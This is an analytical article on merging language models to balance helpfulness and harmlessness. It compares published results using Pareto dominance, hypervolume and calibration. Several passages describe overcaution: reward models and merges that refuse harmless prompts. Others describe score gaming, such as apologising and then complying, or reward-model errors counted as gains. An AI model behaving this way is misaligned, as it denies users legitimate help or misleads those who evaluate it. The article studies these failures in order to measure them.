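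The linear merge beat the line but is still bad at recognising harm. Guessing at random among the four levels would be right 25% of the time, about twice as often as the merge. Random mixing also makes poor use of these two parents. If the developer can tell requests for a harm rating from ordinary conversation, sending each kind to the right parent would score (77.0, 88.0, 73.8). This beats the linear merge by a wide margin on recognition and by 7 points on refusal, but it doesn't dominate the merge, which complies with more benign prompts.

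Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss of recognition to the difference in size between the two updates (task vectors). The refusal parent was trained on about 262,000 examples and the recognition parent on about 9,000, and fine-tuning moved the refusal parent's weights four to five times as far in every layer. The updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they weren't simply cancelling each other. Where the updates would change a weight in opposite directions, TIES favours the larger one, which was the refusal update in 73.5% of cases. Linear averaging has no such rule, but it halves both updates, so the refusal update is still four to five times as large. SLERP gave nearly the same result as linear averaging because the models' weights pointed in almost the same direction.

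To test whether the extra data was responsible, the researchers retrained the refusal parent on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The new parent scored (0.4, 77.0, 69.1).

| Merge with matched data | Recognition | Refusal | Benign compliance | Random mixture with equal refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and SLERP | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 | (18.7, 58.8, 76.5) |
| TIES | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 | (8.2, 69.2, 72.3) |
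| DARE-TIES | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 | (48.5, 29.2, 88.5) |

None of these merges dominates any random mixture or is dominated by one. Each complies with more benign prompts than its counterpart but is worse at recognising harm. The linear merge's advantage in the first experiment therefore disappeared when the researchers changed only the amount of refusal data.

The matched-data test partly supports the size explanation. As expected, DARE-TIES kept more recognition and lost most of its refusal. Recognition did not recover under the other three methods, so the amount of data can't be the whole cause. The new refusal parent also refuses less by itself (77.0% against 88.0%), so the size of the update and the strength of the skill fell together. Choudhary and colleagues suggest separating the two by rescaling the original updates to equal size before merging. They tested only one model with one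 billion parameters, one pair of skills and equal merge weights. Giving the recognition parent a larger weight might have preserved more of what it learned.

### What else the same budget could buy

A merged model can beat its parents and still be a poor use of a developer's budget. A fair comparison has to count training, the tests used to find good merge weights, and the computation needed to run the finished system. For example, combining the parents' predictions during generation takes the same training as merging but about twice the computation per answer.

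Kim and colleagues give a simple account of the training needed for their merges of mathematics, code and instruction-following models. If training the single-subject parents takes 1 unit, the total after merging is still 1, because merging adds no training. MergeMix, which uses trial merges to choose a data mixture and then trains a new model on it, takes 2 units. When a merge loses to MergeMix, it may be partly because MergeMix used twice as much training. These figures leave out the computation needed to test candidate merges.

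They also compared three methods at an equal training budget on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters: an equal merge of single-subject parents, one model trained on an equal mixture of the data, and their own method, which merges parents that were each trained on a different mixture.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 37.00 | 27.78 | 37.65 | 34.14 |
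| Equal data mixture | 32.40 | 24.07 | 43.63 | 33.37 |
| Mixture-trained merge | 32.00 | 34.66 | 45.93 | 37.53 |

The mixture-trained merge has the best average by more than three points, but it dominates neither the equal merge nor the data mixture. On mathematics, it scores five points below the equal merge and 0.4 points below the data mixture. The 0.4-point gap amounts to two answers on a 500-question test and could easily be chance. The budget was equal only for the final training. Kim and colleagues reused the results of an earlier search for good data mixtures and merge weights on a larger model, and they did not count that search in the budget.

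### Merging models or mixing their training data

The most natural alternative to merging a helpful and a harmless model is to train one model on the data used for both. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They tested 15 existing methods, 12 for merging and 3 for mixing data, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They divided ten preference datasets into five groups by the qualities they rate, then used DPO to train a parent model for merging on each group.

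They also introduced RESM, a merging method that breaks each layer's update into its main directions of change. It makes the parent models' directions perpendicular to reduce interference, adjusts how much each parent contributes, and varies the number of directions it keeps from layer to layer.

RESM's average gain was 2% to 5% ahead of data mixing and 1% to 3% ahead of other merging methods. Yang and colleagues calculate the percentage change from the starting model for each of the three qualities, then average the three. An average can rise while one of its parts falls, so checking for dominance requires the separate scores. The table compares RESM with Hummer, the best data-mixing method, which filters out data that pulls the objectives in conflicting directions.

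| Score | Llama 3: start | Hummer | RESM | Mistral: start | Hummer | RESM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, average of eight tests | 58.79 | 60.35 | 59.62 | 41.70 | 42.50 | 43.15 |
| Honesty | 53.50 | 55.60 | 58.20 | 62.17 | 62.05 | 61.50 |
| Salad-Bench (safe answers) | 91.16 | 92.10 | 89.92 | 78.07 | 81.85 | 84.25 |
| OR-Bench (few needless refusals) | 26.97 | 50.11 | 69.27 | 74.68 | 75.28 | 80.25 |
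| Average gain | | 10.16% | 14.97% | | 1.53% | 3.36% |

On Llama 3, RESM is more honest than Hummer and refuses far fewer harmless requests, but it is less helpful and gives fewer safe answers. Hummer scores higher on six of the eight helpfulness tests and ties on another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RESM is less helpful than data mixing on this model.

On Mistral, RESM comes much closer to dominating Hummer. It scores higher on everything except honesty, where it is behind by 0.55 points, or about three answers on a 500-prompt test. Repeating the test could reverse such a small gap, but the reported scores do not show a Pareto improvement.

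The other merges don't dominate Hummer either. On Llama 3, none of the 13 merges, including RESM, is as helpful as Hummer on average, and on Mistral none is as honest. Hummer dominates two of the merges on Llama 3 (TIES and Model Stock) and three on Mistral, including a plain weight average and a rewarded soup. For most pairs, the choice between merging and data mixing is a trade-off.

Most of RESM's average gain on Llama 3 comes from one test, OR-Bench. Harmlessness, the mean of the Salad-Bench and OR-Bench scores, contributes 11.6 of the 15.0 percentage points. All of that comes from OR-Bench, because RESM scores lower than the starting model on Salad-Bench. If a developer treats the two tests as separate objectives, RESM is not a Pareto improvement even on the starting model, though it is if the developer averages them into one objective.

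A second experiment gives stronger evidence for merging. Yang and colleagues trained one model on three groups of data in turn, and compared the final model with a RESM merge of models that had each started from the original checkpoint. On both Llama 3 and Mistral, the merge scored higher on helpfulness, honesty and average harmlessness. This is a Pareto improvement on the paper's three objectives over a model trained on the same groups of data. The improvement also disappears if Salad-Bench counts as a separate objective, because the merge scored lower on it, with 89.26 against 90.63 on Llama 3 and 79.94 against 80.77 on Mistral. A developer should therefore choose the objectives before looking at the results.

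An average also sets a rate at which a gain on one score makes up for a loss on another, and that rate may not suit the product. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, describes an alternative called a desirability function. Its value is unacceptable if any score falls below a chosen minimum, however good the others are, and increases little once performance is good enough. A developer could use one to set a minimum for safe answers, which would be a more careful way to choose between trade-offs, though a higher desirability would not prove dominance either.

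### A trade-off that could pass for a win

An older experiment shows how easily someone could misreport a trade-off. *Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPO, a method that trains one model on several kinds of preference in turn, adding a term at each stage to protect what the model learned earlier. The paper compares SPO with a merge of two Llama 2 models, one trained with DPO to be helpful and the other to be harmless. Both approaches involve two rounds of preference training, so they should need similar amounts of training compute.

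GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time to cancel any preference for position. SPO gave the better answer to 79.0% of the questions in AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, but to only 41.2% of those in a safety test from PKU-SafeRLHF. This is a trade-off, since SPO was more helpful and the merged model was safer, but the average of about 60% could easily be summarized as a win for SPO. Lou and colleagues report both results and say that SPO lost on harmlessness.

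Their other comparisons suggest that the merged model's performance did not fall between that of its parents. The table gives SPO's win rates at 7 billion parameters against the merged model and against DPO models each trained for one objective. A higher win rate means a weaker opponent.

| SPO's opponent | SPO's wins on helpfulness | SPO's wins on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful model | 47.7% | 65.8% |
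| Harmless model | 68.6% | 46.3% |
| Merge | 79.0% | 41.2% |

If these two models were the merge's parents, the merge was less helpful and safer than both. The 13-billion-parameter versions rank in the same order. No random mixture of the parents could be as safe as the merge, so none dominates it, but almost any mixture would have been better for a developer who wanted a balanced assistant. The evidence is indirect because each model was compared only with SPO, and win rates need not be consistent, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

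Lou and colleagues suggest that the harmless parent dominated the merged model because refusing is a simpler pattern than helping. Their training data may have exaggerated the effect, since they had deliberately added flat refusals to make the two objectives harder to reconcile.

They also merged two reward models, but a random mixture of the two does better than the merge. The helpfulness model picked the preferred answer in 67.1% of helpfulness comparisons and 37.1% of harmlessness comparisons, while the harmlessness model scored 35.4% and 71.0%. An equal merge of the two scored 51.2% and 48.2%. Choosing one of the two models at random for each comparison would give about 51.3% and 54.1%, which is slightly better on helpfulness and clearly better on harmlessness.

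In a final test, SPO beat a merge of four DPO models on all four objectives, which did not include harmlessness. It won 66.2% of comparisons on helpfulness, 67.7% on correctness, 73.5% on coherence and 53.3% on verbosity. One model can be said to dominate another only if its win rate is at least 50% on every objective. SPO met that condition, although its margin on verbosity was small.

### When one front beats another

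Some claims compare methods rather than single models, such as the claim that merging gives a better front than training on mixed data. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, extend dominance to sets. One set dominates another if every model in the second is dominated by some model in the first. They also define a weaker relation, in which one set is better than another if it has a model at least as good as each model in the other set, but the other set doesn't have a model at least as good as each of its own.

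Two small sets show why hypervolume can't establish either relation. Suppose that merging produces models at (80, 40) and (60, 60), while data mixing produces models at (70, 50) and (40, 70). With the reference point at (0, 0), the hypervolumes are

merging: 80 × 40 + 60 × 20 = 4,400

data mixing: 70 × 50 + 40 × 20 = 4,300.

Merging has the larger hypervolume, but neither merged model dominates either data-mixing model. A developer who needs harmlessness of at least 65 can only use a data-mixing model. If the developer considers harmlessness below 30 worthless and moves the reference point to (0, 30), the ranking reverses, with a hypervolume of 2,000 for merging and 2,200 for data mixing.

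By contrast, a third method with models at (80, 50) and (60, 70) would dominate both sets and have a larger hypervolume than either, whichever reference point is used.

Other summary numbers have the same limitation. Zitzler and colleagues prove that no measure that scores each set separately, and no finite combination of such measures, can always determine whether one set is better than another. Most can at best show that a set is not worse than its rival, meaning that it is either better or not comparable. A developer who reports hypervolume, average score and spacing together still hasn't shown that one front is better.

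Hypervolume can show that a front is "not worse" than another because it is strictly monotonic, a property *R2 v2* (2024) calls Pareto compliance. In the example, data mixing would have the larger hypervolume from (0, 0) if its front were better, and it doesn't. Similarly, Bone Soup's lead over ordinary merging on helpfulness and harmlessness rules out a better ordinary front, but it doesn't show that Bone Soup's front dominates.

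Even this inference needs a suitable reference point, because a model that falls below that point on any objective adds nothing to the hypervolume. If the reference point is (0, 30), for example, a model at (95, 25) would add nothing, even though it would be the most helpful in the set.

Lou and colleagues rank methods partly by multiplying helpfulness by harmlessness. This product is the hypervolume of a single model when the reference point is zero. A higher product doesn't prove dominance, because the model could still score lower on helpfulness or harmlessness.

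Measures that compare two sets directly can detect dominance. One is the epsilon indicator, the smallest amount that, when added to every score in the first set, makes that set match or beat the second. In the example, it is 10 in both directions, so neither front is better. It is 0 from the third method to data mixing and 20 in the opposite direction, so the third method's front is better. The indicator is less reliable for measuring how much two fronts differ. *Dominance Move* gives an example in which it is 1 in both directions, although one set covers the best trade-offs much more fully.

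For merged models, a developer can usually skip these measures and compare the scores directly, since two methods with a dozen models each give only 144 pairs to check. Direct comparison also shows which models on the rival front no merge dominates, and the developer needs to know this when choosing what to ship.

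## Can a gain on two scores hide a loss on a third?

A model that dominates another on the scores compared can still be worse on a score that was left out. In the first worked example, the merge C at (55, 55) dominates the current assistant D at (50, 55). If the developer also measures honesty, and C scores 60 while D scores 70, replacing D with C is a trade-off rather than a Pareto improvement.

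Adding an objective can undo a Pareto improvement, but it can create one only when two models have identical scores and the new score breaks the tie. C is still more helpful than D, so no further score can make D dominate C. Any two models that already trade one score for another will still do so however many objectives are added. A Pareto improvement is therefore easier to claim with fewer objectives.

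### Merging a model with its own base

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base models, which have had only pretraining, with the instruction-tuned versions from the same developers. Their main objectives were accuracy and calibration, not helpfulness and harmlessness, but they also ran two safety tests.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

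calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and answers another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A low error is only meaningful alongside accuracy, because a model that guesses at random with 10% confidence on a test with ten options per question is perfectly calibrated.

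Instruction tuning made calibration worse in all seven models that Hu and colleagues compared on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy rose in three and fell in four. Calibration worsened mainly because of overconfidence. On the science questions of GPQA, the average confidence of the Gemma 3 models rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no matching gain in accuracy.

Merging recovered much of the lost calibration. For Gemma-3-12B, a SLERP merge with a weight of 0.4 on the instruction-tuned parent scored 44.25% on MMLU-Pro, against 39.82% for that parent, and cut the calibration error from 0.533 to 0.219. The merge dominates the instruction-tuned parent on these two scores. The base model is less accurate than the merge (42.35%) but has a calibration error of only 0.024, so the merge doesn't dominate it.

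The paper's other scores lead to a different assessment. In the table, the merge weight is the instruction-tuned model's share of the merge. The MATH score covers only the hardest problems in that dataset, ToxiGen is a test built on examples of implicit hate speech, and WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

| Gemma-3-12B | Base | Merge at 0.4 | Merge at 0.9 | Instruction-tuned |
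|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 42.35 | 44.25 | 41.43 | 39.82 |
| MMLU-Pro calibration error (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.430 | 0.533 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 19.41 | 40.67 | 76.16 | 77.08 |
| MATH | 16.31 | 38.75 | 55.06 | 55.82 |
| ToxiGen (higher is safer) | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| WMDP (lower is safer) | 56.2 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 56.4 |

A developer who replaced the instruction-tuned model with the merge at 0.4 would gain 4 points on MMLU-Pro and better calibration, but would lose 36 points on instruction following, 17 on mathematics and 43 on ToxiGen. The merge keeps only 0.1 of the 43.2 points that instruction tuning had added to the ToxiGen score. The merge at 0.5, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a simple default, does no better on ToxiGen.

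The loss is easier to miss in the merge at 0.9. Adding one tenth of the base model removed about 65% of the safety gain on ToxiGen, but the merged model is within a point of the instruction-tuned model on instruction following and mathematics, more accurate on MMLU-Pro and better calibrated. A developer who tracked only those other scores would think the merge was well worth making.

A system that sends a random 40% of prompts to the instruction-tuned model and the rest to the base would score about 60.5 on ToxiGen, 17 points above the merge at 0.4. It would also follow instructions slightly better than the merge, and its calibration error would be at most 0.23. The merge is about 3 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro and 7 points more accurate on MATH, so neither system dominates the other. Someone who measured only accuracy and calibration would have considered the merge a clear success.

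No merge in the paper's SLERP experiments is a Pareto improvement over both parents if instruction following is counted. The experiments cover nine merges for each of seven models, and all 63 merges score below their instruction-tuned parents on IFEval. With a different method, DARE-TIES, a merge of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.8 narrowly beat both parents on MMLU-Pro accuracy and calibration, but it scored 35.1 on instruction following, against 73.0 for the instruction-tuned parent.

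Some of the additional tests favour merging. On SimBench, which measures how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers to survey questions and experiments, the best merge scored 20.4, against 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one. Larger models also lost less. The merge of Gemma-3-27B at 0.9 matched or beat its instruction-tuned parent on seven of eight skill and calibration scores, and fell 3 points short on instruction following. Hu and colleagues ran the safety tests only on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the larger merge's effect on safety is unknown.

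### Is a merge at least as safe as its base model?

Hu and colleagues warn that merging brings back weights from a model without full safety training and could weaken safeguards such as refusals. They say their experiments are not a recipe for safe deployment, and that any promising merge needs its own rigorous safety tests.

They also state that "no merged model is less safe than the publicly available base model itself". Their own scores for Qwen2.5-7B contradict this. The base model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen, while all nine merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges gave more correct answers about hazardous subjects than the base did. Across both safety tests, the base model dominates eight of the nine Qwen merges and three of the nine Gemma merges.

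The gaps are small, at most 2.6 points, and some could be chance. The higher WMDP scores may also just reflect better general accuracy, since a merge that answers more questions correctly overall will probably answer more of these correctly too. The paper's argument assumes that a merge is at least as safe as the less safe of its parents. The results show that this isn't guaranteed, though they don't show that merging creates a dangerous model.

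That argument treats the base model as a "safety floor" because anyone can already download it, so a merge that is no less safe adds no new risk. This is a reasonable point about deliberate misuse, if the merge really is no less safe. But it matters little to a developer deciding whether to replace an assistant that people already use. Those users have the instruction-tuned model, so for them the relevant change on ToxiGen is from 86.4 to 43.3.

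The argument also omits what the merge gains. At a weight of 0.4, the merged model has the same ToxiGen score as the base model, but it follows instructions about twice as well and solves more than twice as many of the mathematics problems. A more capable model with the same safety score could be more useful to someone who wants to do harm. Neither safety test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the tests can't show whether this model is.

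### When almost nothing dominates anything

If a short list of objectives can hide a loss, a very long one makes dominance almost impossible. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, work out how quickly this happens. Take two models at random and compare them on m independent scores, ignoring ties. The first model wins on any one score with probability ½, so it wins on all of them with probability (½)ᵐ. The second has the same chance, which gives

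probability that one dominates the other = 2 × (½)ᵐ = 2^(1 − m).

That is 50% for two scores, 25% for three, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. In artificial test problems with 1,024 possible solutions each, Allmendinger and colleagues found that less than 5% of the solutions were on the Pareto front with two objectives, about half with seven and more than 99% with twenty.

Real scores aren't independent. Dominance is more common when scores tend to rise together, as they often do when one model is more capable overall. It is rarer when scores conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do.

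The SLERP sweep of Gemma-3-12B contains eleven models, the two parents and nine merges. On MMLU-Pro accuracy and calibration, only five of them, the base model and the merges at 0.1 to 0.4, are on the observed front. Instruction following improves at every step towards the instruction-tuned parent, while calibration gets worse. Adding instruction following as a third score therefore puts all eleven models on the front, and no further objective could remove any of them.

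With a long list of objectives, the weakest claim about a merge, that no tested model dominates it, is therefore almost automatically true. Dominance also stops being a useful guide to choosing a model. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) points out that search methods which rely on dominance alone can choose almost at random, and that they need some further order of preference. But consistently favouring certain objectives can make the search miss a model that the user would have preferred.

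### Fixed objectives, floors and margins

The first remedy is to choose the objectives before testing the merges. A sensible list includes whatever each parent was trained to do, since averaging is most likely to dilute those abilities. For a merge with a base model, this means at least instruction following and safety. Measuring refusals alone would have missed the loss of harm recognition in the medical merges that Choudhary and colleagues tested. Several scores for the same quality add less, because a chance loss on any one of them can break dominance.

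Another remedy is to set a floor that every acceptable model has to reach, but the outcome then depends largely on the floor chosen. With a ToxiGen floor of 80, every Gemma-3-12B merge fails and only the instruction-tuned model passes. With a floor of 55, the merges at 0.8 and 0.9 also pass, and the one at 0.8 has the best accuracy and calibration on MMLU-Pro of the three. However, it is 28 points less safe than the instruction-tuned model. The base model's score of 43.2 would be a very weak floor, because every Gemma merge reaches it.

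A strict definition of dominance rules out any loss, even one too small to matter. *Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Based on Adversarial Decomposition* (2017) lists looser definitions that researchers have proposed for problems with many objectives. One is ε-dominance, which in its simplest form allows a model to be worse by up to a margin ε on any score. A developer can set a different margin for each objective and also require a worthwhile gain on at least one.

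If the margin allows a loss of up to 3 points on instruction following and none on the other seven scores, the Gemma-3-27B merge at 0.9 counts as an improvement on its instruction-tuned parent, but with a 2-point margin it doesn't. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the scores can therefore get whichever answer they want. The test also has to be precise enough to detect a loss the size of the margin. Five updates that each lose 2 points are all within a 2-point margin, but together they lose 10. Measuring every update against the same original model prevents this.

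### Building a safety floor into the merge

The floors described so far reject bad merges after someone has built them. AlignMerge, which Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, introduced in December 2025, makes a floor part of the merging itself. It starts from an instruction-tuned model and searches for a change in its weights that minimises

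distance from the parents + λ₁ × movement in safety-sensitive directions + λ₂ × [max(0, A_min − A)]².

The distance counts a change in the weights more heavily if it affects the model's predictions more. By itself, this first term gives an ordinary weighted average of the parents' task vectors, so any difference from linear merging comes from the other two terms. The second term penalises changes in the directions that most affect the model's predictions on safety prompts.

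The third term penalizes a merge if A falls below a floor, A_min. A is the Alignment Quality Index, which measures how cleanly a model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe examples. In an example from the paper, the starting model scores 0.90 and the floor is 95% of that, or 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 has no penalty, but at 0.84 the penalty is λ₂ × 0.000225. The floor is soft, meaning a merge can fall below it if this improves the other terms enough.

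Roy and colleagues merged models from five families. They combined an instruction-tuned model, a safety model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and experts trained to follow instructions. The table gives the main scores for Llama 3 8B. MergeAlign is an earlier method that tunes the merge weights on synthetic safety data.

| Llama 3 8B | Alignment index | Toxic answers (%) | Alignment, rated by a model | Instruction following | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
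|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned start | 0.62 | 18.4 | 7.4 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Safety model | 0.78 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 74.6 | 69.2 | 75.4 |
| Expert 2 | 0.57 | 24.1 | 7.1 | 83.1 | 80.3 | 82.2 |
| Simple average | 0.59 | 22.7 | 7.0 | 82.0 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| MergeAlign | 0.73 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 81.2 | 78.0 | 80.3 |
| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 81.5 |

AlignMerge dominates the instruction-tuned starting model on all of these scores, as well as on average toxicity. It also dominates five of the six rival merges. The exception, task arithmetic, follows instructions slightly better (82.7) but gives toxic answers far more often (21.9%). AlignMerge doesn't dominate the safety model, which is less toxic, or Expert 2, which is ahead on all three measures of usefulness. In the other four families, it dominates the safety model too.

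The merge is also well above the line between the safety model and Expert 2. A random mixture of those two with the same rate of toxic answers would score about 76 on instruction following, 6 points lower than the merge. Both safety terms contributed to this advantage. Without the penalty on safety-sensitive directions, the rate of toxic answers rose from 8.3% to 14.7%, and without the floor it rose to 13.9%.

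Some of the gain may come from training rather than merging. For Llama 3, AlignMerge trains the merged weights for 2,000 steps on both instruction-following and safety data. A comparison at equal compute would give the simpler merges the same extra training.

The result also depends on where the floor is set. The paper first defines the floor as a fraction of the instruction-tuned model's index, but its experiments take the target from the safety model. For Llama 3, the first approach gives a floor of at most 0.62, and the second gives one near 0.78. A model merged with another existing method, Fisher-weighted merging, reached 0.65. It would clear the lower floor even though 19.2% of its answers were toxic, slightly more than for the instruction-tuned model.

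Constraining one safety score doesn't protect the others. When Roy and colleagues replaced the alignment index with a limit on average toxicity, the merge produced less toxic text but complied with disguised harmful requests more often than merges that used the index. They present AlignMerge as a way to reduce one kind of damage, not as a guarantee of safety. They tested it mainly on single questions in English and did no large-scale testing with human attackers.

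Roy and colleagues define a refusal rate, a rate of compliance with harmful requests and a rate of helpful answers to safe prompts, but their results tables for the five families report none of the three. A merge could have become less toxic partly by refusing more harmless requests, and the tables would not show it. The tables also omit calibration, although the findings of Hu and colleagues give a reason to check it. AlignMerge is designed to stay close to an instruction-tuned model, so it may have kept that model's overconfidence along with its safety.

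## Do the usual scores measure helpfulness and harmlessness?

Nobody observes helpfulness or harmlessness directly, so experiments on merging build their Pareto fronts with scores from a test set, a reward model or another language model. A merged model that dominates its rivals on those scores is a real improvement only if the scores track helpfulness and harmlessness.

Four kinds of score are common, and a model can raise each of them without getting better.

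| Score | How it works | A way to raise it without improving |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A network trained on people's comparisons gives each reply a number | Imitate a surface feature of the preferred replies, such as an apologetic opening |
| AI judge | A language model follows written instructions to rate a reply or pick the better of two | Add detail the user doesn't need, if the instructions reward detail |
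| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | A classifier or a list of phrases counts refusals | Open with an apology, then answer anyway |
| Compliance rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous | The same tools count replies that aren't refusals | Answer every prompt, including the harmful ones |

Refusal counts depend heavily on the detector. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 biology prompts. Its classifier searches the first 600 characters of a reply for refusal phrases and counts an empty reply as a refusal, so a model that returned nothing would have a 100% refusal rate. Other detectors miss safe replies. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Anthropic's models tended to answer unsafe prompts by pointing the user to support services. The classifier recorded this as engagement, so the models' refusal rates looked low even though the replies gave no harmful help.

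Compliance rates have the opposite weakness, because a model can score well on harmless prompts by rarely refusing anything. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 models refused harmless prompts and complied with harmful ones on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals. Refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the lowest rate but also complied with 29.71% of harmful prompts, so its near-perfect score on harmless ones is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart.

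The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are detected. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports needless refusal rates of 1.33% for Mistral-7B and 1.86% for a model called SafeMoE-XL on 913 prompts from OR-Bench's hard set. Its detector compares the opening of each reply with stock refusals, so a vague reply that never explicitly refuses would be counted as compliance.

### When the training reward is also the test

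Many merging experiments score the merged model with the same reward models that trained its parents. Rame and colleagues did this, for example. To see the problem, write a reward model's number for a reply as

r = q + e,

where q is the quality that people care about and e is the reward model's error. Reinforcement learning raises r without distinguishing the two parts. In the exact solution that DPO relies on, training multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(r/β), which equals exp(q/β) × exp(e/β). Errors therefore grow as strongly as quality does. Suppose that two replies are equally good, but one earns 0.5 more because it opens with an apology. With β = 0.1, training makes that reply exp(5), or about 148, times as likely relative to the other.

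A merge of two close parents behaves roughly like a model trained on the weighted sum of their rewards, and the error in that sum is

w·e(helpful) + (1 − w)·e(harmless).

The merge shrinks an error that only one of the reward models makes, but an error that both make keeps its full size whatever the merge weight.

Scoring the merge with the same reward models then counts these errors as gains. Suppose a merge's true scores are (56, 58), but the reward models give it (68, 70). A rival trained on other feedback has true scores of (60, 60), and the reward models score it correctly. The merge dominates the rival on the reported scores, but the rival is better on both objectives. The merge is then on the Pareto front only when measured by the proxy, the score that stands in for the real objective. Testing on new prompts does little to prevent this, because the reward models are likely to make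 the same errors there.

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked the text of replies as well as their rewards. They trained Llama 2 7B with several multi-objective methods and counted a reply as collapsed if it had fewer than five words, or if it repeated any phrase of up to four words more than three times. When a user announced a plan to extort money from an executive, one model replied "What?" over and over. That reply doesn't help the extortionist, so a harmlessness score is unlikely to penalise it.

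| Method | Collapsed replies (%) | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | 35.4 | 0.378 |
| Rewarded soups (merging) | 31.3 | 0.361 |
| Combined predictions | 49.7 | 0.355 |
| MODPO, a multi-objective form of DPO | 14.0 | 0.507 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 41.9 | 0.633 |
| ParetoHqD | 7.0 | 0.753 |

Rewards-in-Context, which writes the desired scores into the prompt, had the second-largest hypervolume even though 42% of its replies had collapsed. It would rank well above merging on hypervolume alone, although merging produced less broken text.

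The collapse count is rough because it can include reasonable replies. An ordinary list of suggestions can repeat "you can" four times, and one of the very short replies was an emoji answering a user's emoji. Merging also may not have caused the merged model's 31.3% collapse rate. Llama 2 7B collapsed in 18.6% of replies before any of this training, and ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset raised the rate to 35.7%.

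An ablation by Gu and colleagues suggests that the collapses come from the amount and quality of the training data. The researchers themselves attribute the collapses to weighted sums of rewards, which they think teach a model conflicting patterns. But when they used a weighted sum to pick only 100 high-scoring examples for each balance of objectives, the collapse rate was 6.7%, compared with 6.1% when they picked the examples by their own rule.

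The evidence from ParetoHqD's front is also partly circular, because the same reward models select its training examples and score its replies. The low collapse rate is better evidence for the method than the hypervolume, because it is measured without a reward model.

### What harmlessness training teaches a reward model

The harmlessness scores in that experiment came from a reward model built on GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models built on GPT-2 Large and five other small language models, and tested which replies these reward models scored higher.

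They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which by their count has been used to train more than 500 public reward models. For each of the six language models, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They did this with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models in total. The largest had 1.7 billion parameters. The reward models agreed with people's choices on 64% to 75% of held-out comparisons of the kind they were trained on.

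The table gives average accuracy on tests in which a reward model picks the better of two replies. Guessing would score 50%. XSTest includes safe prompts that contain alarming words, and LLMBar's adversarial sets contain replies that look helpful but are misleading or poor.

| Test | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
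| XSTest, should respond | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| AlpacaEval, easy | 17.8 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| LLMBar, natural | 44.4 | 61.4 | 57.2 |
| LLMBar, adversarial (neighbour) | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| LLMBar, adversarial (manual) | 65.5 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| LLMBar, adversarial (GPTInst) | 64.7 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| LLMBar, adversarial (GPTOut) | 63.7 | 40.7 | 43.4 |

The harmlessness-trained reward models nearly always picked the refusal, whether or not the prompt was dangerous. Those built on GPT-2 Large picked the proper answer to a safe XSTest prompt only 3.2% of the time. Gu and colleagues used different reward models, but if a front's harmlessness axis comes from a model of this kind, a merge could score higher on that axis by refusing everything.

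Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that training on both objectives often gives worse results than training on one. Their jointly trained models do score lower on average over eight safety tests, at about 61% against 71% for the harmlessness-trained models. However, five of those tests reward only refusals and two reward only answers. If the two halves of XSTest count equally, the harmlessness-trained models score 52%, the helpfulness-trained ones 51% and the jointly trained ones 75%. The jointly trained models were therefore much better at telling dangerous prompts from safe ones, which an assistant needs to do.

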